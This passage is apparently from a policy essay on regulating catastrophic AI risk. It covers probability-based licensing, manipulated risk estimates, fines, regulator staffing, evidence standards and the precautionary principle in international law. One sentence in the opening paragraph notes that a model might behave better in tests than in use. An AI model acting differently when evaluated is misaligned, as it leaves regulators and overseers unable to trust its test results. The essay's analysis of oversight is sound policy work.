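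This is an ingenious way to make developers reveal what they know, but it addresses only part of the causal doubt. The credal set describes which test results are prohibited, but not how unsure the regulator is that those results would lead to harm. The experiments concern image recognition and fairness, where tests are plentiful, but nobody can sample catastrophes. The system also assumes that developers respond to expected profit, but a company might accept a loss to stay ahead of a rival. A model might also behave better in tests than in use. Such licences are most promising for checking safeguards, for example by measuring how often a model refuses dangerous requests.

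### Legal certainty and manipulated estimates

A law can be precise about an uncertain quantity by fixing the percentile, the method of calculation and the measure companies must then take. Criminal courts already convict on a standard that Kaivanto equates with a probability above 99%. Such a law would be at least nearly as predictable as the present frameworks, many of which commit companies to act only "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what would violate a framework in California. Companies may still object that they cannot plan around a probability that experts keep revising. Governor Hochul had a similar worry about the first version of New York's law, which she said "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity".

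Manipulation is a more serious problem. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds may encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. Under an upper-limit rule, companies could also benefit from exaggerating their precision. If the developer in the example claimed a standard error half as large, the upper limit would fall from 2.62 to 1.95, and the developer would no longer need safeguards. The regulator should therefore prescribe how to calculate the interval and have outsiders repeat the calculation. Keeping the present system would not avoid the problem, because capability tests can be manipulated too. McCaslin and colleagues recall that Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests, even though those tests produced exact measurements.

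Penalties would also have to be larger. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation. New York can seek $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, both 90% lower than before the law was amended, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. If safeguards cost a company $2 billion, these fines alone would give it little reason to add them.

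### Capacity, cost and delay

Regulators may lack the staff to judge these estimates. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. They had assumed that the duties would apply to only five to 15 companies, but warned that the law's computing threshold might soon cover hundreds of models. A unit of 100 would have ten people per company if it oversaw ten companies, but only one person for every two models if it had to assess 200 models separately. Regulators could limit detailed assessments to the most capable models, as the drafters recommended, and use standard tables for the rest.

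Others worry about lost innovation. Industry groups in Europe have promoted an "innovation principle", under which lawmakers would fully assess a rule's effect on innovation. Kaivanto argues that a moderate version is compatible with a moderate precautionary principle, because both require regulators to consider the harm from false alarms as well as misses. The threshold formula already includes both. If delayed medicines and other lost benefits raised the cost of filters to $10 billion, a 14% probability would no longer justify them. Raman and colleagues go too far in the other direction when they write that no benefit can justify an intolerable risk, because a regulator has to compare risks with benefits to decide which risks are intolerable.

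More research can also become an excuse for never deciding. The overlap rule is especially open to this because a company could keep running studies that are slightly too small to settle the question. Each request for more evidence should therefore set a default that applies during the study and a deadline when the regulator will decide on whatever evidence it has. For cheap safeguards, the default should be to keep them in place, as the earlier calculation about waiting suggests.

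### Evidence first, or action first?

Supporters of evidence-based AI policy want rules to rest on demonstrated risks instead of speculation. This can mean using the law to produce evidence. California's legislature, for example, spoke of "building a robust and transparent evidence environment", and its law relies mainly on published frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protections. These measures impose a small enough burden to be justified even if a catastrophe is very unlikely, and they provide evidence for later decisions.

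Another approach is to require strong evidence before any restriction. Kaivanto quotes the writer Adam Thierer, who would permit new technologies by default unless somebody makes "a compelling case" that they will bring serious harm. Critics warn that conclusive evidence may come too late to prevent the harm. Raman and colleagues therefore ask for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety.

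The running example shows how strongly a high standard favours inaction. Suppose a compelling case means a 95% probability that the link is real. Starting from 14%, the regulator would need evidence about 117 times as probable if the link is real as if it is not. In the hypothetical trial, this requires a measurement of about 3.4 or higher, which a dangerous model would produce only 8% of the time. The regulator would therefore fail to act on 92% of dangerous models, although it should add cheap safeguards once the probability reaches 5%. A demanding standard makes more sense for a ban that would be costly and hard to reverse.

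In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, the legal scholars Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They regard the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law, so a lack of scientific certainty cannot excuse inaction when the harm may be irreversible. They combine this with the right to life in human rights law, which they read as requiring states to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them.

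The argument has some force, since a duty to protect life would mean little if it applied only after a danger was proven. But Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the precise content of the precautionary principle. They also rely on general agreement that the probability of extinction is above zero, but that is true of many technologies and would not have satisfied the court in *Pfizer*. A court that accepted the whole argument would still have to decide how likely the harm must be before a state has to act, and which measures would be enough.
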